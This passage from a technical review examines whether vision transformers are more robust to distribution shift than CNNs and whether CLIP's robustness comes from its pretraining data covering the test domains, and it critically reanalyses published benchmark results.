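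Another proposed reason is that transformers rely less on texture. Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues tested this in *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* by counting how often models identified the shape in 1,280 pictures that combine one object's shape with another's texture, such as a cat with elephant skin. Among models trained only on ImageNet, ViT-B/32 scored 40.3% and ResNet-50 scored 23.9%, but ViT-L/16 scored 23.3%. Transformers with 32-pixel patches did better than those with 16-pixel patches, so patch size matters as well as attention. The highest score in the study, 67.4%, came from a very large CNN.

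A model can rely on shape and still be inaccurate. When Naseer and colleagues trained DeiT-S on pictures without their normal textures, it based 93% of its correct decisions on shape, about the same share as people. Its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures was only 52.5%.

Studies disagree on whether transformers lose less accuracy than CNNs when an image's background changes. In *Delving Deep into the Generalization of Vision Transformers under Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) measured how much accuracy fell when objects were pasted onto a random background instead of one typical of their class. Their transformers lost less accuracy than a CNN, even when the CNN was trained with the same augmentation. In Paul and Chen's version of the test, the transformer lost 6.8 points and the CNN 4.6, although the transformer was more accurate on both kinds of background.

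Finally, transformers may be less sensitive to certain image frequencies. Any picture is a sum of wave patterns, from broad bands of light and dark (low frequencies) to fine detail (high frequencies). Paul and Chen added one pattern at a time to 1,000 pictures. The median error rate across patterns was 7.6% for the transformer and 16.4% for the CNN, but most of this gap was present even for the least harmful patterns. At the 10th percentile, the error rates were 6.7% and 13.9%. Between the 10th and 95th percentiles, the error rate rose by 8.4 points for the transformer and 11.0 points for the CNN. The transformer's advantage was therefore mostly general rather than a resistance to particular frequencies.

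There is also little direct evidence that long-range attention matters. Bhojanapalli and colleagues restricted trained transformers to attention between nearby patches, and accuracy fell only gradually. They tested them on ordinary ImageNet images, so attention between distant patches could still matter more under shift.

### The comparisons of 2021

Bhojanapalli and colleagues compared vision transformers with ResNets after pretraining them on 1.3 million, 12.8 million or 300 million images and fine-tuning them all on ImageNet. They concluded that transformers are less robust than ResNets of similar size when pretrained on little data, and at least as robust when pretrained on enough.

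Because OOD accuracy tends to follow ID accuracy, comparing models with nearly equal ImageNet accuracy is more informative. The published scores include one such pair for each pretraining set. The suffixes x3 and x4 mark ResNets with three and four times the usual width, and ImageNet-C is given as accuracy, so higher is better.

| Pretraining pictures | Model | Parameters (millions) | ImageNet (%) | ImageNet-C (%) | ImageNet-R (%) | ImageNet-A (%) |
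|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 million | ViT-B/16 | 86 | 77.9 | 52.2 | 21.9 | 7.0 |
| 1.3 million | ResNet-101 | 45 | 78.0 | 50.2 | 23.0 | 6.3 |
| 12.8 million | ViT-B/16 | 86 | 84.0 | 65.8 | 38.0 | 26.7 |
| 12.8 million | ResNet-50x3 | 207 | 84.1 | 59.9 | 34.0 | 20.4 |
| 300 million | ViT-L/16 | 307 | 87.1 | 76.1 | 65.3 | 44.0 |
| 300 million | ResNet-152x4 | 965 | 87.3 | 73.4 | 68.5 | 51.2 |

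The transformer handles corruptions better in every pair. On ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, it clearly leads with 12.8 million pretraining images but trails with 300 million, even though ImageNet-A's images were selected in a way that should disadvantage ResNets. So with the largest pretraining set, transformers do better on these two tests than ResNets of equal size, but not better than ResNets of equal accuracy. Pretraining data also mattered more than architecture. Going from 1.3 to 12.8 million images raised ViT-B/16's score on ImageNet-R by 16 points, while the largest difference within a pair on that test was 4 points.

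Paul and Chen compared transformers with Big Transfer (BiT) models, a family of scaled-up ResNets, after pretraining both on the 12.8-million-picture set. The optimisers differed, and only the transformers used dropout, which switches off random units during training. ViT-L/16 had a lower mean corruption error on ImageNet-C (45.5) than a large BiT model (58.3). At the highest severity of low contrast, however, some transformers did worse than all the BiT models.

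Their headline result is that ViT-L/16 scored 28.1% on ImageNet-A, 4.3 times as much as a BiT model of comparable size. But their appendix gives that BiT model a score of 10.4%, which makes the ratio 2.7. A ratio of about 4.3 fits a smaller BiT model, which scored 6.4% and has a seventh of the transformer's parameters. Bhojanapalli and colleagues also report 28.1% for ViT-L/16, but they give 25.0% for what appears to be the same large BiT model, which puts the transformer only 3.1 points ahead.

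Paul and Chen's set-up may have lowered the CNN's scores. In their masking experiment, the CNN scored 79% on unmasked pictures, compared with a published accuracy of 84.7%. That gap is too large to be explained by the sample of 1,000 pictures. The transformer scored only about 2 points below its published accuracy. A difference in how they prepared the images could explain this. It would also weaken their results on masking, backgrounds and frequencies, which come from the same CNN.

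They also tested CNNs with added attention blocks, which usually did better than a plain ResNet-50. An EfficientNet with such blocks and 14 million parameters scored 32.7% on ImageNet-R. A small vision transformer with 22 million parameters scored 26.1%, hardly more than the plain ResNet-50's 25.3%. The EfficientNet differs from ResNet-50 in many ways besides attention, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference is due to the added blocks.

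Zhang and colleagues came closer to a fair test by training a BiT model, which is a CNN, with and without DeiT's augmentation. They report that transformers with no more parameters than the CNNs outperformed them by over 5 points under most kinds of shift. But DeiT-S also beat both versions of the BiT model on ordinary ImageNet, so we would expect it to have some lead under shift.

### Matching the training

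Bai and colleagues tried to remove these differences. They trained DeiT-S (22 million parameters) and ResNet-50 (25 million) on ImageNet alone for 100 epochs, or passes through the data, and the two reached almost the same accuracy. They then varied ResNet-50's training. Besides ImageNet-A and ImageNet-C, they used Stylized-ImageNet, which removes local texture from pictures but keeps overall shapes.

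| Model and training | ImageNet (%) | ImageNet-A (%) | ImageNet-C (mCE, lower is better) | Stylized-ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, usual CNN training | 76.9 | 3.2 | 57.9 | 8.3 |
| ResNet-50, DeiT's training | 76.3 | 4.5 | 55.6 | 8.2 |
| ResNet-50, best combination found | 75.7 | 6.3 | 52.3 | 10.8 |
| DeiT-S | 76.8 | 12.2 | 48.0 | 13.0 |

The best combination kept the CNN's usual optimiser and added a smoother learning-rate schedule and two of DeiT's three augmentations. DeiT-S still did better on all three tests, and Bai and colleagues concluded that training differences are not the key to its advantage. But training seems to explain part of it, since better training closed 34% of the gap on ImageNet-A, 57% on ImageNet-C and 53% on Stylized-ImageNet. The largest remaining gap is on ImageNet-A, the test biased against ResNet-50.

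Training both models identically can be unfair to one of them. Switching ResNet-50 to AdamW, DeiT's optimiser, lowered its ImageNet accuracy by a point and raised its corruption error by 2.4. Training each model with its own best settings is fairer, but the comparison then depends on how those settings are chosen. Bai and colleagues chose ResNet-50's best combination of settings by its scores on the shifted tests, which favours ResNet-50, but they tried only a few combinations.

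They also compared larger models trained for 300 epochs. DeiT-S and ResNet-101 had nearly the same ImageNet accuracy (79.9% and 80.2%), but DeiT-S did better by 1.6 points on ImageNet-A, 3.0 on corruption error and 3.2 on Stylized-ImageNet. ResNet-101 has twice as many parameters, so the comparison doesn't control for model size.

Two further experiments suggest that the advantage comes from the architecture. The first used distillation, in which a student model learns to reproduce a teacher's output probabilities. A ResNet-50 taught by DeiT-S scored 5.2% on ImageNet-A, while a DeiT-S taught by ResNet-50 scored 10.9%, so each student stayed close to the usual score for its own architecture. The second experiment placed transformer layers on top of a small ResNet. With the same training, this hybrid beat ResNet-50 by 1.1 points on ImageNet-A and 2.5 on Stylized-ImageNet. DeiT-S had beaten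 ResNet-50 by 7.7 and 4.8 points, so adding attention layers closed about a seventh of the gap on ImageNet-A and half of it on Stylized-ImageNet.

The rest of the gap could come from other parts of the transformer. DeiT-S cuts the picture into patches, normalises its activations less often than a ResNet does and uses a smoother activation function called GELU. Bai and colleagues found that the choice of activation function can matter a great deal. After training on adversarial examples, DeiT-S kept 40.3% accuracy under a strong attack and ResNet-50 kept 32.3%, but giving ResNet-50 GELU raised its accuracy to 40.3% too. Their matched test on shifted pictures can therefore show a benefit from the transformer design as a whole, but not from attention in particular.

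### Building a CNN from transformer parts

Two members of the same team, with two new colleagues, took the design apart in *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* They gave every small model DeiT's 300-epoch training and about the same amount of computation. Their CNNs use depth-wise convolution, which filters each channel separately and so makes large filters affordable. They then borrowed features from transformers while leaving out attention:

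1. Cut the picture into 16-pixel patches at the input, as a ViT does.
2. Enlarge the filters from 3 × 3 to as much as 11 × 11, so that each one covers more of the picture.
3. Keep only one activation layer and one normalisation layer per block instead of three of each.

They tried this on four CNN designs. The one below ended up closest to DeiT-S in ImageNet accuracy.

| Model | ImageNet (%) | Stylized-ImageNet (%) | ImageNet-C (mCE, lower is better) | ImageNet-R (%) | ImageNet-Sketch (%) |
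|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 78.4 | 9.9 | 51.2 | 39.2 | 27.7 |
| DeiT-S | 79.8 | 16.2 | 42.8 | 41.9 | 29.1 |
| Depth-wise CNN | 79.6 | 12.1 | 49.0 | 42.5 | 29.5 |
| The same CNN with 16-pixel patches | 78.0 | 16.2 | 43.8 | 43.8 | 30.6 |
| The same CNN with all three changes | 79.9 | 19.3 | 41.6 | 46.0 | 32.8 |

Before any of the three changes, the depth-wise CNN matched DeiT-S on renditions and sketches and trailed it on the other two tests. Patches alone closed the whole gap on Stylized-ImageNet and 5.2 points of the 6.2-point gap in corruption error. They lowered ImageNet accuracy by 1.6 points, so higher in-distribution accuracy can't explain the gain under shift. With all three changes, each of the four CNN designs beat DeiT-S on all four shifted tests.

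Wang and colleagues chose filter sizes and layer positions partly by results on these same tests, while DeiT-S got no such tuning. This may partly explain their CNN's 1.2-point lead on corruption error, but its leads of about 4 points on renditions and sketches are harder to explain this way. The tests also leave out ImageNet-A, where the CNN still trailed the transformer. Results for larger models are harder to interpret because the CNNs were trained differently from DeiT.

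These experiments show that a CNN can match a transformer's robustness without attention. Attention may still contribute to DeiT-S's robustness, because two designs can reach the same score in different ways.

*An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest* (Pinto, Torr and Dokania, 2022) also found that recent CNNs, particularly ConvNeXt, could be as robust as the best transformers and sometimes more so, but that neither family was consistently more robust. ConvNeXt is a CNN with many design choices taken from transformers, so comparing models by family reveals less and less about attention.

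### A century of yearbook portraits

Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*, studied shift over time, which none of these tests covers. Their image data are 37,921 portraits of American high-school seniors from 1905 to 2013, which the models classify as male or female. Hairstyles, clothes and image quality change over that period.

They trained a separate model for each of 104 years, using all the portraits up to that year, and tested it on every year. The results form a temporal drift matrix M, in which

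M_ij = accuracy on year j of the model trained on data up to year i.

The diagonal entries M_ii give accuracy on held-out portraits from the last training year. Entries with j > i give accuracy on years the model has not yet seen. Three numbers summarise the matrix:

ID score = average of M_ii over all i

Future score = average of M_ij over all pairs with j > i

Decay = ID score − future score

For example, suppose the data covers three periods. A model trained on the first period scores 90% on the first, 80% on the second and 70% on the third. A model trained up to the second period scores 92% on the second and 84% on the third, and a model trained up to the third scores 94% on the third. The ID score is the average of 90%, 92% and 94%, which is 92%. The future score is the average of 80%, 70% and 84%, which is 78%, so the decay is 14 points.

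Holzinger and Colletti trained twelve architectures from scratch: three sizes each of plain CNNs, ResNets, vision transformers and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), whose design does not encode which pixels are neighbours. They also trained linear probes on nine frozen pretrained encoders, including CLIP. The results are averages over five random seeds. The table averages the models in each family, and its last column gives the decay of models trained on data up to 1944.

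| Family | ID score (%) | Future score (%) | Decay (points) | Decay from 1944 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CNNs | 90.7 | 77.4 | 13.3 | 16.7 |
| ResNets | 88.7 | 75.6 | 13.1 | 16.2 |
| MLPs | 80.0 | 69.3 | 10.7 | 12.4 |
| Vision transformers | 72.9 | 63.7 | 9.2 | 20.3 |
| Frozen encoders | 71.8 | 62.6 | 9.1 | 21.4 |

Holzinger and Colletti conclude that the features that make a model accurate in its own period are also the first to go out of date. A CNN detects small local patterns wherever they occur in an image, which helps it find the details that best separate the classes in a given period. Maps of the pixels that most affected the output fit this account. When the training data ran to 1970 rather than 1950, the CNN relied mainly on the eyes, while the MLP used the whole frame. The maps don't establish that those features caused the decay in accuracy.

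Attention has little to do with the pattern among the frozen encoders. Two of the nine are CNNs, and they decayed by 8.7 and 9.2 points, within the transformers' range of 7.9 to 10.4. One of the CNNs, a ConvNeXt, had the highest future score of the nine, 70.6%.

The two text tasks gave different results. In the first, models predicted the star rating of Amazon reviews from 2014 to 2023 and were scored by squared error, with equal weight for each rating. Recurrent networks, which read a text word by word, had an average decay of 0.117, transformers 0.092 and a simple network that ignores word order 0.080. But the transformers had the lowest average error on future reviews, 0.802, against 0.813 for the recurrent networks and 0.841 for the simple network. In the second task, models assigned scientific abstracts to seven subjects. Every model trained for it lost 2.7 to 3.4 points of AUROC, whatever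 its architecture.

These text results can't isolate the effect of attention either, because every trained model received its word vectors from RoBERTa, a frozen transformer. An encoder's stability also varied with the dataset. DeBERTa-v3, another frozen transformer, had the smallest decay of all on the reviews but the second largest on the abstracts.

### Is slower decay robustness?

The vision transformers lost less accuracy over time than the CNNs, but they were less accurate both at the start and in later years. A CNN would therefore be the better choice for labelling future portraits. The loss over time is a gap between ID and OOD accuracy, the same kind of gap that made zero-shot CLIP look robust on the camera-trap pictures.

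Guessing gets 50% here, so models that start closer to 50% have less accuracy to lose. As a share of their accuracy above 50%, the plain CNNs lost 33%, the ResNets 34%, the MLPs 36%, the vision transformers 40% and the frozen encoders 42%. By this measure the ranking reverses, and the CNNs are the most robust family. There is no single correct way to adjust for different starting accuracies, and the ranking depends too much on the adjustment to support a firm conclusion.

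The decay score also mixes drift with the amount of training data. A model trained up to 1905 contributes one entry to the diagonal and more than a hundred to the future score, while a model trained up to 2012 contributes one to each. If the matrix is complete, models from the earlier half of the years, which have less training data, supply about 75% of the future entries but half of the diagonal.

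This can produce decay without any drift. Suppose three successive models score 60%, 80% and 90% on every period because each has more data than the last. The ID score is 76.7%. The future score averages 60% twice for the first model and 80% once for the second, which gives 66.7%, so the decay is 10 points. Models that gain the most from extra data will have the largest decay of this kind, which could partly explain why the CNNs' decay is so large. The study's curves of accuracy against time gap have the same weakness, since only the early models can be tested on years far ahead.

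Looking at one training cut-off at a time avoids this problem. For models trained up to 1944, the vision transformers lost 20.3 points and the plain CNNs lost 16.7, which reverses the overall order. The other cut-offs that Holzinger and Colletti report are harder to interpret. For the 1905 cut-off, accuracy was near chance and came in steps of ten points, which suggests a tiny test set. For the 1978 and 2012 cut-offs, every model family had negative decay, probably because the portraits from those years were harder than later ones.

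The vision transformers in this experiment were also unrepresentative of vision transformers in general. They had between 75,000 and 2.2 million parameters, compared with 22 million for DeiT-S, and were trained on small portraits without pretraining. The largest had an ID score of 68%, while an MLP of similar size reached 85%. Holzinger and Colletti acknowledge that they did not match capacity across the model families, and that the smallest CNN, ResNet and MLP decayed less than their larger versions.

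### What a fair test would hold fixed

To isolate attention, researchers would have to change only the step that passes information between parts of the image. They could replace self-attention in DeiT-S with large depth-wise filters and keep everything else the same, including the patches, normalisation and activation function. Training another version with attention only between neighbouring patches would help separate the two properties that Naseer and colleagues describe, because the attention weights would still depend on the image but patches could no longer attend directly to distant ones.

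For a fair comparison, all versions would need the same pretraining images, augmentation and input resolution. The optimiser is harder to hold fixed, because AdamW suits DeiT-S and harms ResNet-50. A reasonable compromise is to give each version the same number of hyperparameter trials and choose among them using only in-distribution data. The test images should not have been filtered using either kind of model, which rules out ImageNet-A.

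Researchers cannot always match two models on both size and ID accuracy, as with DeiT-S and ResNet-101. They could instead train each version at several sizes and on several amounts of data, with repeated seeds, and fit a line for each version's OOD accuracy against its ID accuracy. If attention itself helps, the version with attention should have the higher line over the range of ID accuracies that both versions reach. Researchers should also repeat the test with a much larger pretraining set, because the ranking of transformers and ResNets on ImageNet-R changed twice as the pretraining data grew from 1.3 million to 300 million images.

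## When pretraining data already contain the test domain

Extra pretraining images raised scores on ImageNet-R far more than the choice between a transformer and a CNN did. The models may have learned more general features from these images, or the images may have included paintings and drawings like those in the test. Researchers have studied this question most closely for CLIP.

In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP on 400 million captioned images from the web and tested it zero-shot on seven datasets with natural shifts, including ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet. Compared with ImageNet models, CLIP narrowed the gap between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy under shift by up to 75%. The best CLIP model matched a ResNet-101 on ImageNet but lost far less accuracy under shift, so low ImageNet accuracy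 doesn't explain its smaller gap.

Radford and colleagues suggested that a model never trained on ImageNet cannot learn patterns that hold only in that dataset. They added that it could still use spurious correlations shared by its pretraining data and the test sets. CLIP's robustness might also come from its large and varied data, or from learning with language.

### Five possible causes

*Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) considers five possible explanations for CLIP's robustness: the size of the training set, the kind of pictures in it, the training captions, the text prompts used at test time, and the contrastive loss, which pulls matching pictures and captions together. Earlier experiments had already ruled out size, because training on random subsets of the data changed accuracy but not effective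 robustness.

To test whether captions improve robustness, they recovered the Flickr titles, tags and descriptions of 463,622 ImageNet training pictures. They trained one model on the pictures with these captions, as CLIP is trained, and another on the same pictures with class labels. On most shifts the two followed roughly the same line, far below OpenAI's CLIP. But the captioned model reached only 31.5% on ImageNet and 2.7% on ImageNet-Sketch, so a small benefit from language would have been hard to detect.

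Fang and colleagues' other experiment on language used the captioned pictures in YFCC-15M. Training on these does make CLIP more robust. They took a ViT-B/16 pretrained on the pictures alone and fine-tuned it on the 11% whose title or description named exactly one ImageNet class. This model scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% under shift. A CLIP model trained with all the captions scored 37.9% and 19.9%, and the two models had similar effective robustness.

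Prompts and the loss function made little difference either. In over a hundred trials with different prompts, some prompts increased effective robustness, but only as much as mixing in random guesses would have. Models trained with contrastive losses on ImageNet pictures had little or no effective robustness. Fang and colleagues conclude that CLIP's robustness comes almost entirely from its training distribution. Language helps indirectly, because captions let researchers train on pictures that nobody has labelled.

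They credit the diversity of the training pictures, but their experiments can't separate diversity from coverage of the test domains. A model might learn from varied photographs what dogs have in common across settings. Or the web data might contain so many drawings of dogs that ImageNet-Sketch is no longer a new domain.

### Copied pictures and contaminated domains

Web data full of dog drawings would be a case of domain contamination, even if it contained no copies of the test pictures. Radford and colleagues looked only for copies, using a duplicate detector on 35 test sets. The median overlap with the pretraining data was 2.2%. This overlap rarely changed overall accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points, and the largest gain they found was 0.6 points. They could not check how many duplicates the detector had missed among 400 million pictures.

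### Removing pictures that resemble the test

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, removed more than copies. They started from LAION-200M, a version of LAION-400M without near-repeats, and added ImageNet's training pictures. They measured the similarity s(x, t) of two pictures as the cosine between their CLIP image vectors. For ImageNet-Sketch, the procedure was as follows:

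1. For each test sketch t, find the most similar picture in ImageNet's training set and record its similarity, s*(t).
2. Remove every LAION picture x for which s(x, t) > s*(t) for at least one test sketch t.
3. Train a CLIP model with a ViT-B/32 image encoder from scratch on the remaining pictures.

Suppose the ImageNet picture closest to a test sketch of a violin has a similarity of 0.6 to it. Pruning then removes a LAION violin sketch with a similarity of 0.8 but can keep a LAION trumpet sketch with a similarity of 0.5. After pruning, the training data are no closer to any test sketch than ImageNet is.

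| Training data | Pictures removed (millions) | ImageNet (%) | ImageNet-Sketch (%) | ImageNet-R (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-200M and ImageNet | 0 | 68.7 | 50.2 | 72.9 |
| Pruned against ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 | 68.3 | 44.8 | 69.4 |
| Pruned against ImageNet-R | 5.7 | 68.7 | 46.9 | 69.5 |
| Pruned against six test sets | 12.4 | 68.1 | 44.1 | 67.9 |

Pruning the training data against ImageNet-Sketch lowered CLIP's score on that test by 5.4 points. But the pruned model still scored 30 points above the roughly 14% that the trend for ImageNet models predicts at the same ImageNet accuracy. Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that close resemblance between training and test images explains little of CLIP's performance, and that CLIP must have learned more general features because of the scale and diversity of its data.

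They also warned that they had not removed a whole domain. That would require a classifier that recognises every sketch, and they were unsure whether a tattoo, or a small drawing on an object in a photograph, counted as a sketch.

### Removing the whole style

A year later, a team with many of the same members built such a classifier. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) labelled 19,000 LAION-200M pictures by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous. They judged mainly by texture, counting pictures with fine, realistic texture as natural and those with flat or simplified texture, such as sketches and cartoons, as renditions. When two more annotators relabelled 3,000 of the pictures, the majority vote matched the original label for 93% of them.

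They trained classifiers on 13,000 of these pictures and chose a threshold at which 98% of the validation pictures a classifier accepted belonged to the class. At that threshold, the classifier for natural pictures accepted only 41% of the natural ones. LAION is so large that this still left 57 million pictures for the LAION-Natural dataset and 16 million for LAION-Rendition.

The test sets also needed cleaning. A hand-labelled sample of 1,000 pictures from DomainNet's paintings contained 101 natural images, and a hand-labelled sample of 1,000 from its photographs contained 111 renditions. Filtering with the classifiers cut ImageNet-R from 30,000 pictures to 15,847.

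The team then trained the same kind of CLIP model on several datasets of 57 million pictures each. The table gives average accuracy over five natural test sets and seven sets of renditions.

| Training data | Natural, original sets (%) | Renditions, original sets (%) | Natural, cleaned sets (%) | Renditions, cleaned sets (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural | 36.88 | 21.98 | 39.72 | 17.81 |
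| LAION-Natural with 13 million pictures replaced by renditions | 37.28 | 40.48 | 38.97 | 40.78 |
| LAION-Natural with 16 million pictures replaced by renditions | 36.92 | 41.46 | 38.58 | 42.07 |
| Random sample of LAION-200M | 37.62 | 40.66 | 36.99 | 39.58 |

On the cleaned sets, the model trained on LAION-Natural scored 17.81% on renditions, while the model trained on a random sample scored 39.58%. The LAION-Natural model was not worse in general, since it did slightly better on natural pictures. The random sample also contains ambiguous pictures, such as collages, which LAION-Natural leaves out. These pictures can't be the main reason for the difference, because replacing 13 million natural pictures with clear renditions raised the score to 40.78%.

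On most rendition sets, models trained only on natural pictures had about 40% of the accuracy of models trained on random samples. This ratio was stable from 4 million to 57 million training pictures.

The 2023 pruning did not reveal this effect because it left most of the drawings in place. It removed a sketch only if the sketch was closer to a test picture than any ImageNet picture was. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues ran their classifiers on the data pruned against all six test sets and found that at least 6.4%, or about 12 million pictures, were still renditions. LAION-200M originally contained at least 16 million, so the pruning removed only about a quarter of them. A model can learn from a sketch of a trumpet how lines represent objects, which may help it recognise a sketch of a violin.

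These counts may be far too low. The team estimates that 8 to 14% of the images in LAION-200M are renditions, but 4,978 (26%) of the 19,000 pictures they labelled by hand were renditions. If those pictures were a random sample, as the team says, the classifiers missed many renditions.

ImageNet's training set is much cleaner. The strict classifiers labelled only 0.4% of its images as renditions, and ResNet-50s performed about equally well whether they were trained with or without its non-natural images. Sketches are therefore still a fair test for models trained on ImageNet alone.

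The experiment was limited to CLIP models with a ViT-B/32, and its largest training set was a seventh the size of OpenAI's. At 98% precision, about a million pictures in LAION-Natural may not be natural, though any renditions among them would make the measured effect too small. The team did not match the objects in the natural pictures and the renditions, so part of the gain from renditions may come from the choice of objects.

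The experiment also covers only one kind of shift. On ImageNet-V2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, which consist of photographs, models trained on LAION-Natural had about the same effective robustness as models trained on the full mixture. Renditions therefore can't explain CLIP's robustness on those sets. That robustness may come from the variety of the web photographs, or from photographs that closely resemble the test images.

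### Seen in pretraining, but not learned

A model can train on a test image without learning the answer it will be tested on. The largest overlap Radford and colleagues found between CLIP's pretraining data and a test set was 21.5%, on a test of identifying where a photograph was taken. This overlap raised CLIP's accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, perhaps because the captions of the duplicated images often did not mention the location.

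Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, propose a more general account, the Alignment Hypothesis. It holds that a model fine-tuned from CLIP will do well on a picture if and only if pretraining has already placed the picture close to the name of its class. They measure this before fine-tuning:

AlignmentScore(I, T) = f_I(I) · f_T(T) / (‖f_I(I)‖ ‖f_T(T)‖).

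Here f_I(I) is the vector of the picture I, and f_T(T) is the vector of a text T such as "a photo of a coyote". The score is the cosine of the angle between them.

They compared the alignment score with each test picture's similarity to its nearest neighbour in LAION-400M, using five DomainBed datasets and a recent fine-tuning method. Accuracy rose only weakly with this similarity, but rose from almost zero to almost 100% as the alignment score increased.

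Teterwak and colleagues discarded test pictures that scored below 0.15, many of which had wrong labels, and those above 0.4, which often contained the class name as written text. They then split the remaining pictures at a score of 0.21. In the table, CLIPood and MIRO are fine-tuning methods that keep the model close to its pretrained state. The last row gives results for a model trained on data from every domain, including the test domain.

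| Model | Well aligned, five datasets (%) | Poorly aligned, five datasets (%) | Well aligned, Terra Incognita (%) | Poorly aligned, Terra Incognita (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 79.0 | 48.1 | 36.8 | 4.5 |
| ERM | 71.1 | 47.0 | 42.0 | 16.5 |
| CLIPood | 84.7 | 57.1 | 63.5 | 19.9 |
| MIRO with averaged weights | 84.1 | 57.2 | 62.6 | 24.9 |
| Trained on all domains | 91.0 | 75.8 | 93.4 | 83.2 |

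Poorly aligned pictures are harder in general, since even the model trained on all domains scores 15 points lower on them than on well-aligned ones. But this doesn't fully explain the other methods' lower scores, because the best of them trails that model by 6 points on well-aligned pictures and by 19 on poorly aligned ones. The gap is 58 points on poorly aligned camera-trap pictures, perhaps partly because the model trained on all domains had already seen the backgrounds at the test cameras.

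The words "if and only if" are too strong. MIRO with averaged weights correctly classified 87.8% of the poorly aligned pictures in PACS, while zero-shot CLIP correctly classified only 36.8% of the well-aligned camera-trap pictures.

The hypothesis is also partly circular. Zero-shot CLIP picks the class with the highest cosine, and the alignment score is the cosine for the correct class, so the score partly measures whether CLIP already recognises the picture. Teterwak and colleagues also chose the threshold of 0.21 because accuracy began to rise sharply there. The score predicts well which pictures a fine-tuned CLIP model will classify correctly, but it doesn't explain how the alignment arose. Domain contamination is one possible cause. DomainNet's clip art falls mostly in the well-aligned group, and Teterwak and colleagues suggest this is because clip art is common on the web.

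### Harder tests for CLIP

Retraining CLIP without a test domain takes a lot of computation. The 28 or so models in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* took about 8,000 hours on A100 graphics processors. In *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild*, Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried two substitutes that need less computation.

In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet and tested it on 33 other datasets. They scored each dataset's distance from ImageNet by averaging two measures, one based on images and the other on class names. The fine-tuned model did worse on more distant datasets, with a correlation of −0.76. The correlation was only −0.10 for the image measure alone and −0.61 for the class-name measure alone, so the combined score seems to reflect unfamiliar classes more than unfamiliar domains.

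In the other, they tried to make CLIP forget DomainNet. They trained the image encoder so that a classifier could not tell DomainNet pictures from random noise, and continued ordinary training on 595,000 captioned pictures to preserve CLIP's other abilities. As a control, they trained another copy on the captioned pictures only.

| Test set | Original CLIP (%) | Captioned pictures only (%) | After unlearning (%) |
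|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet sketches | 57.9 | 57.2 | 45.5 |
| DomainNet clip art | 64.3 | 67.0 | 53.0 |
| DomainNet photographs | 80.5 | 80.7 | 73.3 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 32.3 | 31.5 | 30.7 |
| ImageNet | 54.2 | 52.0 | 48.8 |

Compared with the control, the unlearned model lost 12 points on DomainNet's sketches but less than 1 point on ImageNet-Sketch, a smaller loss than on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Son and colleagues take the drop on DomainNet as a sign that the unlearning worked, but the model had forgotten something about DomainNet, not sketches as a style. It is therefore a poor substitute for a CLIP model that has never seen a drawing.

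The paper's own fine-tuning method, CLIP-DCA, averaged 52.1% on the 33 datasets when applied to this model, against 49.0% for standard fine-tuning with the same captioned data. CLIP-DCA trains the classifier to ignore features that reveal a picture's style, using generated pictures in 512 styles such as pixel art. Those pictures restore some coverage of styles, which is a problem in a test of unseen domains. Coverage alone doesn't explain the lead, though, because the generated pictures added only 0.1 points without the part of the method that separates style from class.

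### Whether covering more domains counts as robustness

Training on sketches is not a problem for someone who needs a model to label sketches. Domain generalisation, however, concerns whether training on some domains also helps with others.

*When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2025) tested this with training sets of similar size that combined photographs with other styles from DomainNet. A CLIP model trained almost entirely on photographs scored 19.5% on sketches. Adding clip art, infographics, paintings and simple doodles, but no sketches, raised the score to 30.1%. A model that also trained on sketches of the tested classes reached 44.3%. The other styles therefore closed about 43% of the gap, and this gain is domain generalisation in the strict sense.

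Partial coverage of a domain was less useful. When Kempf and colleagues trained a model on the other styles plus sketches of some classes, it scored 28.1% on sketches of the remaining classes, slightly less than with no sketches at all. It may have learned that a sketch always shows one of the classes it had seen sketched. Accuracy rose to 36.9% when the training sketches instead showed classes that were not among the possible answers. On the doodles, even the most varied training sets failed if they contained no doodles of the tested classes.

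Pretraining data from the web also have gaps. Zero-shot CLIP classified only 88% of the handwritten digits in MNIST correctly, fewer than logistic regression on the raw pixels. Radford and colleagues found almost no similar images in CLIP's pretraining data. They called it naive to assume that a large and varied training set will make all data effectively in-distribution.

Adding domains to the training data is a legitimate way to make a model more useful, and often the most effective way when developers know where people will use it. But accuracy on a covered domain, such as sketches, is closer to a measure of ID accuracy than of OOD accuracy, and it is weak evidence about domains the data don't cover. Some of those domains, such as images from a future scanner, don't exist yet when developers collect the data.

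### What "unseen" can mean

Researchers could look for renditions in LAION because it is public. OpenAI has not released CLIP's training data, and the developers of many newer models do not disclose theirs.

*OODBench* (2026) uses the training data of open models to judge what is OOD for closed ones. It reports with 95% confidence that the training data of at least 90% of open models overlap by no more than 5% with a selection of unusual pictures from the training part of COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs. It uses this as a premise for treating similar pictures from COCO's validation part as OOD for closed models. The inference works only if closed models have similar training data to open ones, but a company with more data may well have included more of a famous public collection. Low overlap with a particular set of pictures also doesn't rule out domain contamination, as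 the 2023 pruning experiment showed.

Radford and colleagues could rule out any overlap with ObjectNet because its pictures were newer than CLIP's dataset. A recent date rules out copies of the test images, but the training data may still contain other images from the same domain, such as older sketches when the test images are new sketches.

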